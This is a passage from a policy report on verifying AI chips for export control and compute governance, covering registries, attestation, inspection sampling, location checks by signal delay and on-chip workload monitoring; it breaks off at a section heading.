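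The scope of the proposals matters when training is spread across small holdings of chips. Baker and colleagues limit theirs to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which protects ordinary users from intrusion. But they also aim to confirm that nobody has a large decentralised collection of chips, which seems hard to do without some record of small owners. Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring may have to extend to relatively small data centres if states try to train in secret. They recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, partly because distributed training can make separate sites work as one. They also suggest moving chips into a small number of monitored facilities, where individuals and companies could still own them. That would make inspection much easier, but it would greatly change how people use their own equipment.

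### Identifiers and how far to trust them

A registry entry is only as reliable as the link between the number on file and the physical chip. The simplest link is a label on the server or chip. Labels are cheap and inspectors can read them through a camera, but anyone can copy one, so they are useful mainly for locating hardware.

A serial number burned into the chip is better, and Shavit's scheme relies on one. But Scher and Thiergart write that "Basic serial numbers are not adversarially robust", and Avellar and Grunewald warn that cheaters could take a chip's identifier and attach it to a different chip. A matching serial number is good evidence that an honest owner's records are accurate, but weaker evidence when the owner may have prepared to deceive the inspector.

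The strongest identifier in current use is a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer stores in the chip. The chip uses this key to sign statements about its identity, called attestations. The manufacturer also files a matching public key. To verify a chip's identity, an inspector sends it a new random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. A copied label cannot produce the signature, and a recording of an earlier reply fails because the random number has changed.

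Nvidia's H100 has a secret key that it can use to prove its identity when queried. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well the chip protects this key, and they think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states. If somebody extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. They estimate that new chips with better protection would take at least two years. The chip also has to be switched on to reply, so the method does little to track chips stored in a warehouse or shipping crate.

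Sastry and colleagues mention another possibility, a physically unclonable function, which works like a fingerprint based on tiny accidental differences between chips. It would be much harder to copy than a number. They treat the cheapest way to add a reliable identifier without damaging the chip as an open question.

The protection a registry needs depends on who is trying to fool it. Ansari argues that designers of AI governance hardware should aim for evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than absolute protection against it. This standard suits a registry well, because an inspector who finds signs of tampering has already learned most of what the check was meant to find out. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips quickly by serial number, then checking doubtful cases with attestation from the running chip.

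### Ways of checking an entry

Avellar and Grunewald describe methods that BIS, exporters or accredited private auditors could adopt within about a year. They rated how well each would work against well-resourced buyers with state links, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers who exist to supply prohibited customers. "High" means all three would find the method difficult to evade, "medium" means a sophisticated actor could evade it, and "low" means an actor with moderate resources could defeat it alone. They based the ratings on their own judgement, without tests.

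| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access to the owner's premises or systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Video walkthrough | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Short-notice return of a chip | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |

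They also rate signal-delay checks, which the next section covers, as high.

A document check traces a random sample of chips through their paperwork, from the export licence and invoice through the carrier's tracking data to the receiving warehouse's log. Software could do much of the reading. But companies can forge papers and hide behind complicated ownership, and tracing every sale through the reseller network would be unworkable. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose using document checks only to confirm that American companies and their overseas subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers. The same papers are more useful in a registry, where auditors can compare them with somebody else's records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that inspectors compare registry entries with factory output logs, customs documents and the purchase records of large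 cloud companies.

Before an on-site inspection, the owner sends an inventory, a floor plan and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors pick chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the inventory and photograph what they find. It is difficult to know which chips ought to be there. BIS has export licences and filings, but these give the total a customer has received over the years, not what is in the building now. Ordinary record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs, but Data Center Validated End Users, which are foreign data centres with advance approval to receive controlled chips, must keep them and report every six months. A registry would in effect extend that duty to many more owners.

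Smugglers can still deceive inspectors during a visit. In 2026 US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China and had staged non-working replica servers to satisfy inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people who meet them, look for signs of tampering with labels, and make sure that the equipment works. Their "high" rating for on-site visits makes sense only if inspectors do these things rather than just count boxes and read stickers.

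Inspecting by video costs much less than travelling to the site. Inspectors can watch through permanently installed cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material, or direct a staff member carrying a camera through the building. The main reason for the "medium" rating is that AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre. Auditors can make faking harder with requests that staff could not have prepared for, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code the auditors have just sent. Fixed cameras can carry their own cryptographic identity and sit in each other's field of view, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another. Avellar and Grunewald also mention laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors combine with cameras to detect movement around guarded items, so that a cheat would have to fool both kinds of sensor at once.

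In a short-notice return, the owner sends the chip to the inspector. BIS would draw serial numbers at random from the registry and tell the owners to send those chips, within perhaps 24 to 48 hours, to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check them and send them back. A chip in a forbidden country would be hard to deliver on time, and a late or missing chip would lead to an investigation. The idea comes from Fist and Grunewald's 2023 paper on smuggling.

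Avellar and Grunewald do not expect recalls to disrupt data centres much, because data centres already swap out failed chips. BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve while the original was away. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's number on it, so the researchers suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A successful return shows that the chip was probably in the right country when the request arrived, but it is little evidence of who had been using it. The method also depends on the registry more than any other does, because BIS cannot recall a chip whose owner it cannot name.

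### How many chips to check

Inspectors would check only a sample of chips each year. Shavit's paper calculates how many chips they would have to sample to catch an illegal training run, and the same kind of reasoning applies to a registry.

Let f be the fraction of registered chips that are not where the registry places them. An inspector who picks one chip at random finds it in place with probability 1 − f. If the inspector picks s chips, each independently of the others, the probability that all of them are in place is (1 − f) multiplied by itself s times, or (1 − f)^s. The probability P of finding at least one missing chip is whatever remains:

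P = 1 − (1 − f)^s

Rearranging gives the number of checks needed for a chosen P:

s = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)

If 2% of the chips are missing, inspectors need to check 149 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.98) = 148.3.

| Share of chips missing | Checks for 95% odds | Checks for 99% odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
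| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The total number of chips does not appear in the formula, and it hardly affects how many checks are needed. If 2% of chips are missing, inspectors who never pick the same chip twice need 148 checks for a registry of exactly 10,000 chips and 149 for a registry of ten million. But 2% of ten million is 200,000 chips, which is far too many to lose. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs only 10,000. To notice that many missing among ten million, a regulator would need roughly 3,000 checks (the bottom row of the table). That is still a manageable number of chips to check, but getting to them is difficult.

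If 10,000 chips are in one data centre, inspectors can check 149 of them in one visit. If 2,500 owners hold four chips each, 149 randomly chosen chips would be at about 145 different addresses, because few would share an owner. One inspector visiting three addresses a day would need nearly ten weeks to reach the same single conclusion about the 10,000 chips.

Checking all four chips at each address can reduce the number of visits inspectors need, depending on how the losses are distributed. If the 200 missing chips came from 200 different owners, 8% of addresses would be missing a chip, and the formula gives 36 visits. If 50 owners had each lost all four, only 2% of addresses would be missing chips, and inspectors would again need about 145 visits. The second pattern seems more likely in cases of deliberate diversion, since an owner who sells illegally has little reason to keep any of the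 chips.

Short-notice returns suit scattered chips better, because 149 parcels replace the 145 visits. However, while sending back one chip would barely affect a data centre with 10,000, a laboratory with four would lose a quarter of its computing power until the chip or a loan replacement arrived. Regulators could also make fewer checks by concentrating on places where they expect more chips to be missing. Where 10% are missing, for instance, 29 checks are enough.

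The formula assumes that a check always exposes a missing chip. If a replica or a swapped serial number fooled inspectors half the time, the chance of a random check exposing a missing chip would fall from 2% to 1%, and inspectors would need 299 checks instead of 149. Better identifiers therefore reduce the number of checks needed. The formula also assumes that inspectors choose the chips at random, so it no longer holds if the owner can steer them towards a convenient rack.

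A chip may be missing because its owner forgot to record its replacement, rather than because someone diverted it. If owners failed to record a year of ordinary replacements at the 0.45% rate, a sample of 149 chips would include at least one missing chip with a probability of 1 − 0.9955^149, or about 49%. If 2% of chips were missing, inspectors would expect to find about three in the sample. A regulator would have to decide in advance how many missing chips justify an investigation, and prompt reporting of failed chips would make that decision easier.

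### Chips that never entered the registry

If inspectors sampled 149 chips from the registry and found them all in place, that would be good evidence that less than 2% of the registered chips had moved. It would provide no evidence about unregistered chips, including those sold before the registry began. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where its inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and missed the secret nuclear weapons programme of the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then moved to assessing everything it knew about a state's nuclear activities.

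For chips, the nearest equivalent is to compare totals. If factories reported making one million chips and owners declared 980,000, the difference of 20,000 would be visible without any inspection. Sales records would show where to start looking. Avellar and Grunewald add that inspectors can sometimes learn something useful without any list. If export records suggest that a very large number of chips went to a building that could not house them, someone has probably broken the rules.

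People are the other source of information. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six ways of verifying an agreement, and note that these could be ready sooner than anything that needs new hardware. How well they work against hidden chips depends on how many people know about the chips and how loyal those people are. A concealed data centre needs builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Four chips in a small office may need only one person, so scattered holdings would often have nobody to report them, and a registry would depend more on the sale records that first led to the owner.

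## Verifying a chip's location by signal delay

Inspectors who check scattered chips spend most of their time travelling between owners. Signal delay, the time a chip takes to answer a landmark server, lets a regulator confirm over the internet that a chip is still in roughly the right place. The regulator could then check thousands of small holdings without visiting any of them. This is a fairly cheap way to show that a chip has not gone to a distant country, but it is much less useful for working out which building the chip is in, and it cannot identify the person using it.

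### One check from start to finish

Suppose a hosting firm has registered an H100 in Singapore, and a regulator wants to know whether the chip is still in the region. The regulator has a landmark server in a Singapore data centre and a copy of the chip's public key from the registry.

The server sends the chip a new random number and starts timing. When the signed reply arrives, the server stops timing and checks the signature, as an inspector would in an ordinary attestation check. The owner can't change the result by altering the chip's clock, because the calculation uses only the server's clock.

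The greatest possible distance d between the chip and the server is

d = v × t / 2

where t is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and v is the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The formula divides by two because the signal makes the trip twice. In ordinary glass fibre, light covers about 200 km in a millisecond. In a vacuum it covers 300 km.

If a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply in 8 milliseconds (ms), the chip is at most 200 × 8 / 2 = 800 km away, because light travels about 200 km per ms in glass fiber. Radio and satellite signals can travel faster than that, so a cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms, and get 300 × 8 / 2 = 1,200 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 17.3 ms over any kind of link, so the chip is not in Shenzhen.

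However, the check has not shown that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km away, well inside both circles. Assuming the signal travels at light speed, the reply would have to reach the server within 2 ms to rule out Kuala Lumpur.

Anything that slows the reply, including the time the chip takes to sign, makes the chip look farther away than it is. At fibre speed, each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away. With several landmarks, the chip must lie inside every circle, so the regulator can narrow the area to where the circles overlap.

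*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned implementation outline, proposes that each landmark first establish the chip's identity over an encrypted connection, then time about 20 exchanges in a row and keep only the fastest, the one that other traffic delayed least. Most AI chips cannot run this procedure themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server would handle the messages. The check is secure only if that processor can pass on the AI chip's signatures but cannot produce them.

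### From cloud storage to AI chips

Researchers developed delay checks before people worried about AI chips. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes one check for locating a website's visitors and another for locating its servers, with uses such as online voting and fraud reduction. Other researchers wanted to catch cloud companies that moved customers' data abroad to save money.

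Asher Brass and Onni Aarne applied the idea to AI chips in 2024, in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. They pointed out that a chip smuggler might go to great lengths to fool a location check, whereas a cloud company trimming its costs probably would not. Showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country is much easier than finding one that could be anywhere in the world, a hard task with several problems they left unsolved. They thought chip designers should probably add the easier check as soon as possible.

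They expected software alone to be enough, and later work supports this. According to Avellar and Grunewald, engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, so the method does not require a new generation of chips. TechInformed reported that Nvidia has also developed software that estimates which country a chip is in, partly from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. A working prototype shows that the chip can respond and that a server can time the response, but it does not show how often the check would wrongly flag honest owners across thousands of sites.

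### Why GPS and network maps serve less well

A phone can find its position to within a few metres, so a regulator might reasonably ask why it should accept a circle hundreds of kilometres wide for a chip. The table gives the precision that Brass and Aarne attribute to the three families of methods.

| Method | How it works | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | The device works out its position from satellite signals and reports it | 3–100 m | Signals are easy to fake and often fail indoors |
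| Network maps | The regulator looks up the device's internet address, or the wifi routers and phone masts near it | 50–500 m | The owner can make traffic appear to come from elsewhere |
| Signal delay | A trusted server times the device's reply | 10–1,000 km | Slow networks widen the circle |

GPS relies on the owner's equipment to report a chip's location, so the regulator has to trust the receiver, which accepts any radio signal that looks like a satellite's. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and one research team built a device for about $200 that faked them. Researchers at the University of Texas also steered an $80 million yacht off course without setting off any alarm on its instruments. GPS works badly where AI chips usually are, because its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*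 explains. Receivers that resist faking generally need extra antennas or sensors, and an AI chip has little room for those.

Network maps have a similar defect, because an internet address identifies a point on the network and the owner can route traffic through a relay somewhere else. Locating a chip from nearby wifi routers or phone masts would require an antenna and would still rely on public systems with a long record of abuse. Brass and Aarne think either approach might be good enough for a large company that is very afraid of getting caught, but not for an owner with a real incentive to cheat.

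Signal delay is less precise than satellite positioning, but the regulator makes the measurement itself, and there is a physical limit on how far the owner can distort it. The unsigned outline suggests combining the two methods near sensitive borders, using authenticated signals from Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. The owner would have to install an antenna, so this would suit a few large border sites better than thousands of small ones.

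### Slow networks and false alarms

Brass and Aarne tested the idea on real network timings. In their example, a Japanese company installs a controlled chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal between data centres in the two cities takes 4.665 ms one way on average, or 9.33 ms there and back. Light in fibre travels about 933 km in 4.665 ms, so the chip is within that distance of Osaka. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the regulator can rule out Shanghai as the chip's location.

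If the company instead resells the chip to a restricted buyer in Shanghai, the round trip takes 48.48 ms and the circle grows to a radius of 4,848 km, which covers most of China. This does not prove that the chip is in China, but the regulator can no longer rule that out and has grounds to investigate.

The honest chip passes only because the calculation uses fibre speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same 9.33 ms gives a circle with a radius of 1,400 km, which just includes Shanghai. Tokyo is only about 400 km from Osaka, but the signal took more than twice as long as it would have over a straight fibre. After some experiments with real timings, Brass and Aarne thought the stricter vacuum-speed calculation might fail honest chips more than half the time.

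Signals are slow because internet traffic follows commercial arrangements between network companies and seldom takes the shortest path. Brass and Aarne describe a packet from Moscow to New York that could pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering about 11,050 km to reach a city 7,500 km away. In the worst cases, the delay is too long to narrow down a location at all. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is around nine times as far. The formula turns 356 ms into a maximum distance of 35,600 km, which rules out nowhere, since no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

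Signal delay is likely to locate chips less precisely for small owners than for large data centres. A university department or start-up may connect through an ordinary broadband line that adds 10 ms or more to every exchange. At fibre speed, that adds at least 1,000 km to the radius of the circle in which the chip could be. Regulators would most like to check these chips remotely, but their location estimates may be the least precise.

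To reduce false alarms, the unsigned outline would have landmarks calibrate themselves by timing signals to other landmarks at known distances. They would then estimate distance using a curve that about 95% of the measured links fall under, instead of assuming that signals travel in straight lines at full speed. This produces smaller circles but replaces a physical limit with a statistical one. Roughly one link in twenty is faster than the curve allows, so a chip on such a link could be farther away than calculated.

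Repeating the check also helps. If one reading in twenty were too slow by chance, three in a row would be too slow about once in 8,000 attempts. But a roundabout route can last for months, so slow readings on the same line are not independent. Repetition mostly removes the effect of temporary congestion. The outline therefore suggests comparing readings over hours or days and then examining the route itself, if necessary by asking the internet provider. An official would open a formal case only after that.

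A regulator can also compare a chip's response time with its past response times. If a chip has answered in 6 ms for a year and suddenly takes 15 ms, it may have moved, even though neither figure gives its exact position. Delays can also jump when network companies change their routes, so a jump would only be a reason to ask the owner about it. A slower route would normally affect every chip in a building, so a thousand flagged chips might mean only a handful of sites to call.

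### Where the landmarks go

A landmark can show that a chip is outside forbidden territory only if the chip's reply arrives sooner than any reply from that territory could. The deadline depends on how far the landmark is from the nearest forbidden place. The table gives the deadline for four pairs of cities, counting only the second city in each pair as forbidden.

| Landmark | Forbidden place | Distance | Deadline at fibre speed | Deadline at light speed |
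|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17.3 ms |
| Osaka | Shanghai | 1,360 km | 13.6 ms | 9.1 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

An ordinary, somewhat indirect connection can easily meet Singapore's deadlines. The Gdansk deadline is so short that a chip would probably have to be in the same city as the landmark, with a very good connection, to meet it. Brass and Aarne therefore propose a few landmarks for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, and at least one for each major city or subregion in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia. They think several dozen landmarks would probably be enough to show that chips are not in restricted countries.

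Locating chips more precisely takes many more landmark servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimates that good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500. The unsigned outline cites studies that were accurate to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. The outline proposes renting the servers from cloud companies, preferably at sites with direct connections to the chip owners' internet providers, because a detour through a cloud company's private network would add delay and distort the measurement.

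Landmarks also have to be out of reach of anyone with a reason to tamper with them. Landmarks inside a restricted country would make measurements there more precise, but local authorities could gain access to the machines. In one experiment that Brass and Aarne cite, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated position by about 700 km. Newer methods tolerate some corrupted landmarks, and a regulator could rent servers from several companies so that no single break-in would affect many of them.

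Owners can also interfere with the timing. Slowing the replies only makes the chip harder to clear, so a regulator with a firm deadline loses little. Speeding up the signal is a more serious problem. A private line can be faster than the public internet, so a calculation based on ordinary networks might place the chip closer than it is. No signal can travel faster than light, but a regulator that relies on that limit has to accept more false alarms or pay for more landmarks.

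Avellar and Grunewald's "high" rating implies that even buyers with state links would find the method difficult to evade. Brass and Aarne were more cautious. They expected it to deter companies that fear exposure, but expected a determined, well-equipped state to get round it, at some cost and with some risk of mistakes. The two views are compatible if "difficult" does not mean "impossible". A state would have to maintain the deception continuously for every diverted chip, and one failure could lead investigators to the supplier.

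### What CSET's comparison found

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the broadest comparison of ways to locate chips. Published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), it assesses location checks as a tool for enforcing export controls. Interest in these checks stems from the scale of smuggling. One estimate is that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026, an interview with Feldgoise).

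The CSET team reviewed five categories of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS, network maps and signal delay. The team judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

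CSET disagrees here with Avellar and Grunewald, who rate short-notice returns, a kind of mail-in inspection, as highly effective. The disagreement may be about how often embassy staff would recognise a replica or a swapped serial number, which nobody seems to have measured.

The CSET team compared the cost-effectiveness of the two remaining methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, they modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any scenario. This makes sense given the cost of travel. A landmark network could query all 10,000 scattered chips from the earlier example in one day, while inspectors needed about 145 visits to check a sample.

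Running 10 million scenarios tests how the result responds to different assumptions, but all of them use the same model structure, so they are not 10 million separate pieces of evidence. Detection per dollar also leaves out the follow-up work, because a delay check only produces a suspicion and somebody still has to visit the site to confirm it. CSET recommends using delay checks and inspections together, with inspections to follow up the leads.

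Estimates of the cost of verifying location by signal delay differ considerably. In 2024 Brass and Aarne estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. They roughly guessed that each landmark would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald's 2026 estimate is under $1 million for the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The number of landmarks could explain part of the gap. At Brass and Aarne's prices, running 50 landmarks would cost $100,000 to $325,000 a year, and running 500 would cost $1 million to $3.25 million.

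Even $12.5 million would buy only about 310 H100s at $40,000 each. Both estimates cover software and servers, but neither seems to include the investigators who would follow up on the alarms. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial".

CSET expects the method to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, though Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The CSET team also think that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. Voltgrid News reported in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle with that radius covers over 1,250 square miles, enough to contain a whole city, so the method cannot reliably tell one data centre from another nearby.

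This error matters for export controls only near borders, but it matters much more to a regulator trying to tell whether chips within a single country are gathered in one place or spread out. Brass and Aarne hoped that location checks might reveal large clusters of active chips, but said this would be impractical if the error exceeded several kilometres. At CSET's figure, 1,000 chips in one building would look much the same as 1,000 spread across 50 offices in the same city.

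CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. BIS could later require whichever method worked best. A single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. To avoid conflicts of interest, a third party certified by BIS would run the landmark servers. Nvidia's own software uses servers that belong to Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in its customers passing the check.

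### Chips that cannot answer

Like any attestation, a delay check cannot work on a chip that is switched off. It also needs an internet connection and an owner who lets the messages through. Smugglers who divert a shipment in transit would therefore not trigger an alarm, though the regulator might notice later that the chips had never answered.

Some data centres are air-gapped, meaning that their operators keep them disconnected from outside networks for security. Many military sites would presumably be among them. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the proposed Chip Security Act, says the bill would let owners of such sites use periodic on-site audits instead of signal-delay checks. This solves the practical problem but brings back the cost of visits. The regulator would also have to rely on inspectors at the sites where an owner could most easily train a model unobserved.

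A chip's failure to reply can still be informative if the regulator knows which chips should reply. With a registry, the regulator could list every chip that had not replied within, say, 30 days of delivery. Some chips with honest owners would also fail to reply, because firewalls normally block unexpected messages from outside and chips break down. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a registry of one million working chips would lose about 12 a day to ordinary faults. The unsigned outline would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning, so that officials could set those cases aside.

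A hidden data centre could stay offline more easily than sites that train one model together, because those sites have to exchange updates over the internet. The chips that trained Covenant-72B did so roughly every 20 minutes. If chips in a run like that fail to reply to a location check, their owner can hardly claim that the building has no internet connection, though a regulator would have to notice the traffic first.

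### Secret keys and hardware fingerprints

A timing measurement can verify a chip's location only if the reply came from that chip. A device with a stolen key could sit near the landmark and answer correctly while the real chip was on another continent.

James Petrie, who works on compute security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's public documents place the key on the chip, where it is very small. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools. That protects the key well against a broker who moves a few hundred servers, but less well against an intelligence agency with a laboratory and plenty of chips to practise on.

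In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel propose recognising the hardware itself instead of relying on a key, so there would be no stored secret to steal. Their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

If a test of 100 comparisons produced no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 3%, by the same arithmetic that applies to inspections. At that rate, the system would make about 300,000 mistakes each time it checked 10 million chips. Larger trials could narrow the range considerably, and they would also have to include chips that have aged, run hot or had their software updated.

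A fingerprint would also need some of the protections that a key already provides. The measurement would have to depend on a new challenge each time, and it would have to be quick enough, or closely enough tied to a quick reply, for the timing to be evidence of the chip's location. Someone would also have to record each chip's fingerprint when its identity was beyond doubt. The factory is the obvious place to do this for new chips. For chips already in use, an inspector would probably have to take the first reading in person, after which the chip could answer remotely.

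### Who is using the chip

The hosting firm could pass every location check and still rent all its chips to a customer in a country where the same chips would be illegal to sell. Its 1,000 H100-equivalents in Singapore could all answer within 8 ms, with genuine signatures, from an address an inspector has confirmed.

The customer loses very little by being far away. Chips in a training run exchange data with one another inside the building, so their speed does not depend on their distance from the customer. The customer uploads the training data, starts the run and collects the result at the end. A model with 72 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it out of Singapore in about 19 minutes, while the chips stay there.

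Delay checks cannot detect who is renting a chip, because the landmark times only the path between itself and the chip, which is the same for every renter. The CSET team lists this as one of the method's limits, according to Voltgrid News, and the unsigned outline puts the use of cloud chips in permitted countries outside its scope. Supporters see the same limit as an advantage for privacy. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that a check "would reveal nothing about what's going on inside the chip". An owner can therefore accept the check without exposing customers' data.

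Avellar and Grunewald treat location, user and use as three separate things to verify, each with its own methods. To check users, they propose stricter KYC checks, in which software searches company filings for hidden links to restricted organisations, backed by independent audits of whether exporters carry out their checks. They rate both methods "medium" and note that this kind of screening works before a sale and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

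An exporter could check how chips are used by comparing the customer's stated purpose with its actual line of business, a method Avellar and Grunewald rate "low". They give a "medium" rating to audits of how much computing capacity cloud providers supply to each customer. These audits come closest to addressing the remote-rental problem, but the auditors would need access to the providers' systems. Some of this is becoming a legal duty under new US Commerce Department rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it will apply worldwide.

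A confirmed location still helps indirectly with remote use, because a regulator can then identify which firm has the chips and which government can order that firm to open its customer records. If the thirteen firms that shared one training run in the earlier example were all in Singapore, one authority could demand their records and compare them. If they were in thirteen countries, no government would have a particular reason to ask the others for records.

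## On-chip features that measure or limit use

Location checks cannot reveal a training run that one customer has spread over thirteen hosting firms. To detect one, a regulator would need information about the computing itself. Researchers have proposed four kinds of on-chip feature to measure or limit it. Meters would count a chip's operations, and signed workload reports would record what software it ran. Link limits would cap how many chips can work together, and licences would let a chip run only while an authority kept renewing its permission. Commercial chips already contain parts of each, mostly to protect customers' data or to sell optional functions. Making them withstand an owner who wants to defeat them is a much harder engineering problem.

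### Counting operations

A meter on an AI chip would work somewhat like an electricity meter. A hardware counter would go up with every unit of work. At set intervals the chip would sign the reading, as it does in an ordinary attestation check, and the regulator would add the figure to the chip's total.

A meter could measure arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, traffic to other chips or energy use, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. The report cites James Petrie, who argues for counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are fairly easy to track and hard to falsify. But cycles also pass while a chip waits for data, so a regulator who relied on them would tend to overestimate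 the size of a training run.

Ansari compares three ways of building the meter. Adapting the counters on the H100 would be cheapest, but owners can access them through the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. Manufacturers could instead put a separate processor in a sealed case with the chip, or scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Ansari recommends adapted counters for domestic rules, where owners mostly cooperate, and the sealed processor for international agreements.

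### Signed workload reports

An auditor would need a record of a chip's software and data to learn what kind of work it did. The usual starting point is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Cloud companies use these environments to reassure customers that nobody is looking at their data.

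When the machine starts, the environment records a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the original changes. During training, the environment adds hashes of the code and data, and hardware keys in the machine sign the record. The developer later gives the auditor the record along with the code and data. If the auditor recomputes the hashes and they match, the machine very probably loaded that code and data.

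*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing records of this kind in 2025. It notes that a developer could still run other software without such a record. An auditor would therefore also need a meter reading to check whether the signed records account for all the chip's work. The environment also has to withstand tampering, and Nvidia's version did not claim to be secure against sophisticated physical attacks.

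In April 2025 Nvidia's system also did not yet work across several servers, as any large training run requires, although the company had suggested that it would extend the system. The slowdown may be small. *EnclaveX* (2026), a research system that covers both an ordinary processor and an Nvidia H200, added only about 1% to the time standard attestation takes, though the verification service it used could not yet check all the H200's measurements. Alpay and Alpay (2026) note in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that many rented chips give the customer no access to the manufacturer's attestation. A regulator would often need the cloud provider's help to get a signed report.

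### Measuring the chip from outside

Some researchers have looked for evidence that does not depend on the manufacturer's security features. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes puzzles that a chip solves more slowly when it is also doing other heavy work, so the solving time helps reveal hidden activity. The paper stresses that this is statistical evidence, not cryptographic proof.

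In the newest test, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to one H200 and recorded its supply current during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). A statistical model learned the pattern of permitted work, in this case idling and inference, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. During a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

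Earlier in 2026, other researchers had trained classifiers on examples of both training and permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy using a chip's current, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using its internal readings. But detection fell to 43% when Rahman and Tajdari tried one disguise that their classifier had not been trained on. Kimpson's method partly avoids this problem because it needs no examples of cheating.

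Kimpson tested a single chip with a small model and assumed a cheat who did not adapt to the detector. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, the hosting firm's 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 a day, so a regulator would have to ignore brief alarms and look for ones that lasted. That seems reasonable, since a large run takes weeks. The recording of permitted work is a more serious problem, because when Kimpson mixed some training into it, the monitor could miss hidden training later without any sign of failure. Each monitored chip also needs a probe fitted to it, which is much more practical in a data centre than across 50 small offices.

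### Limits on linking chips

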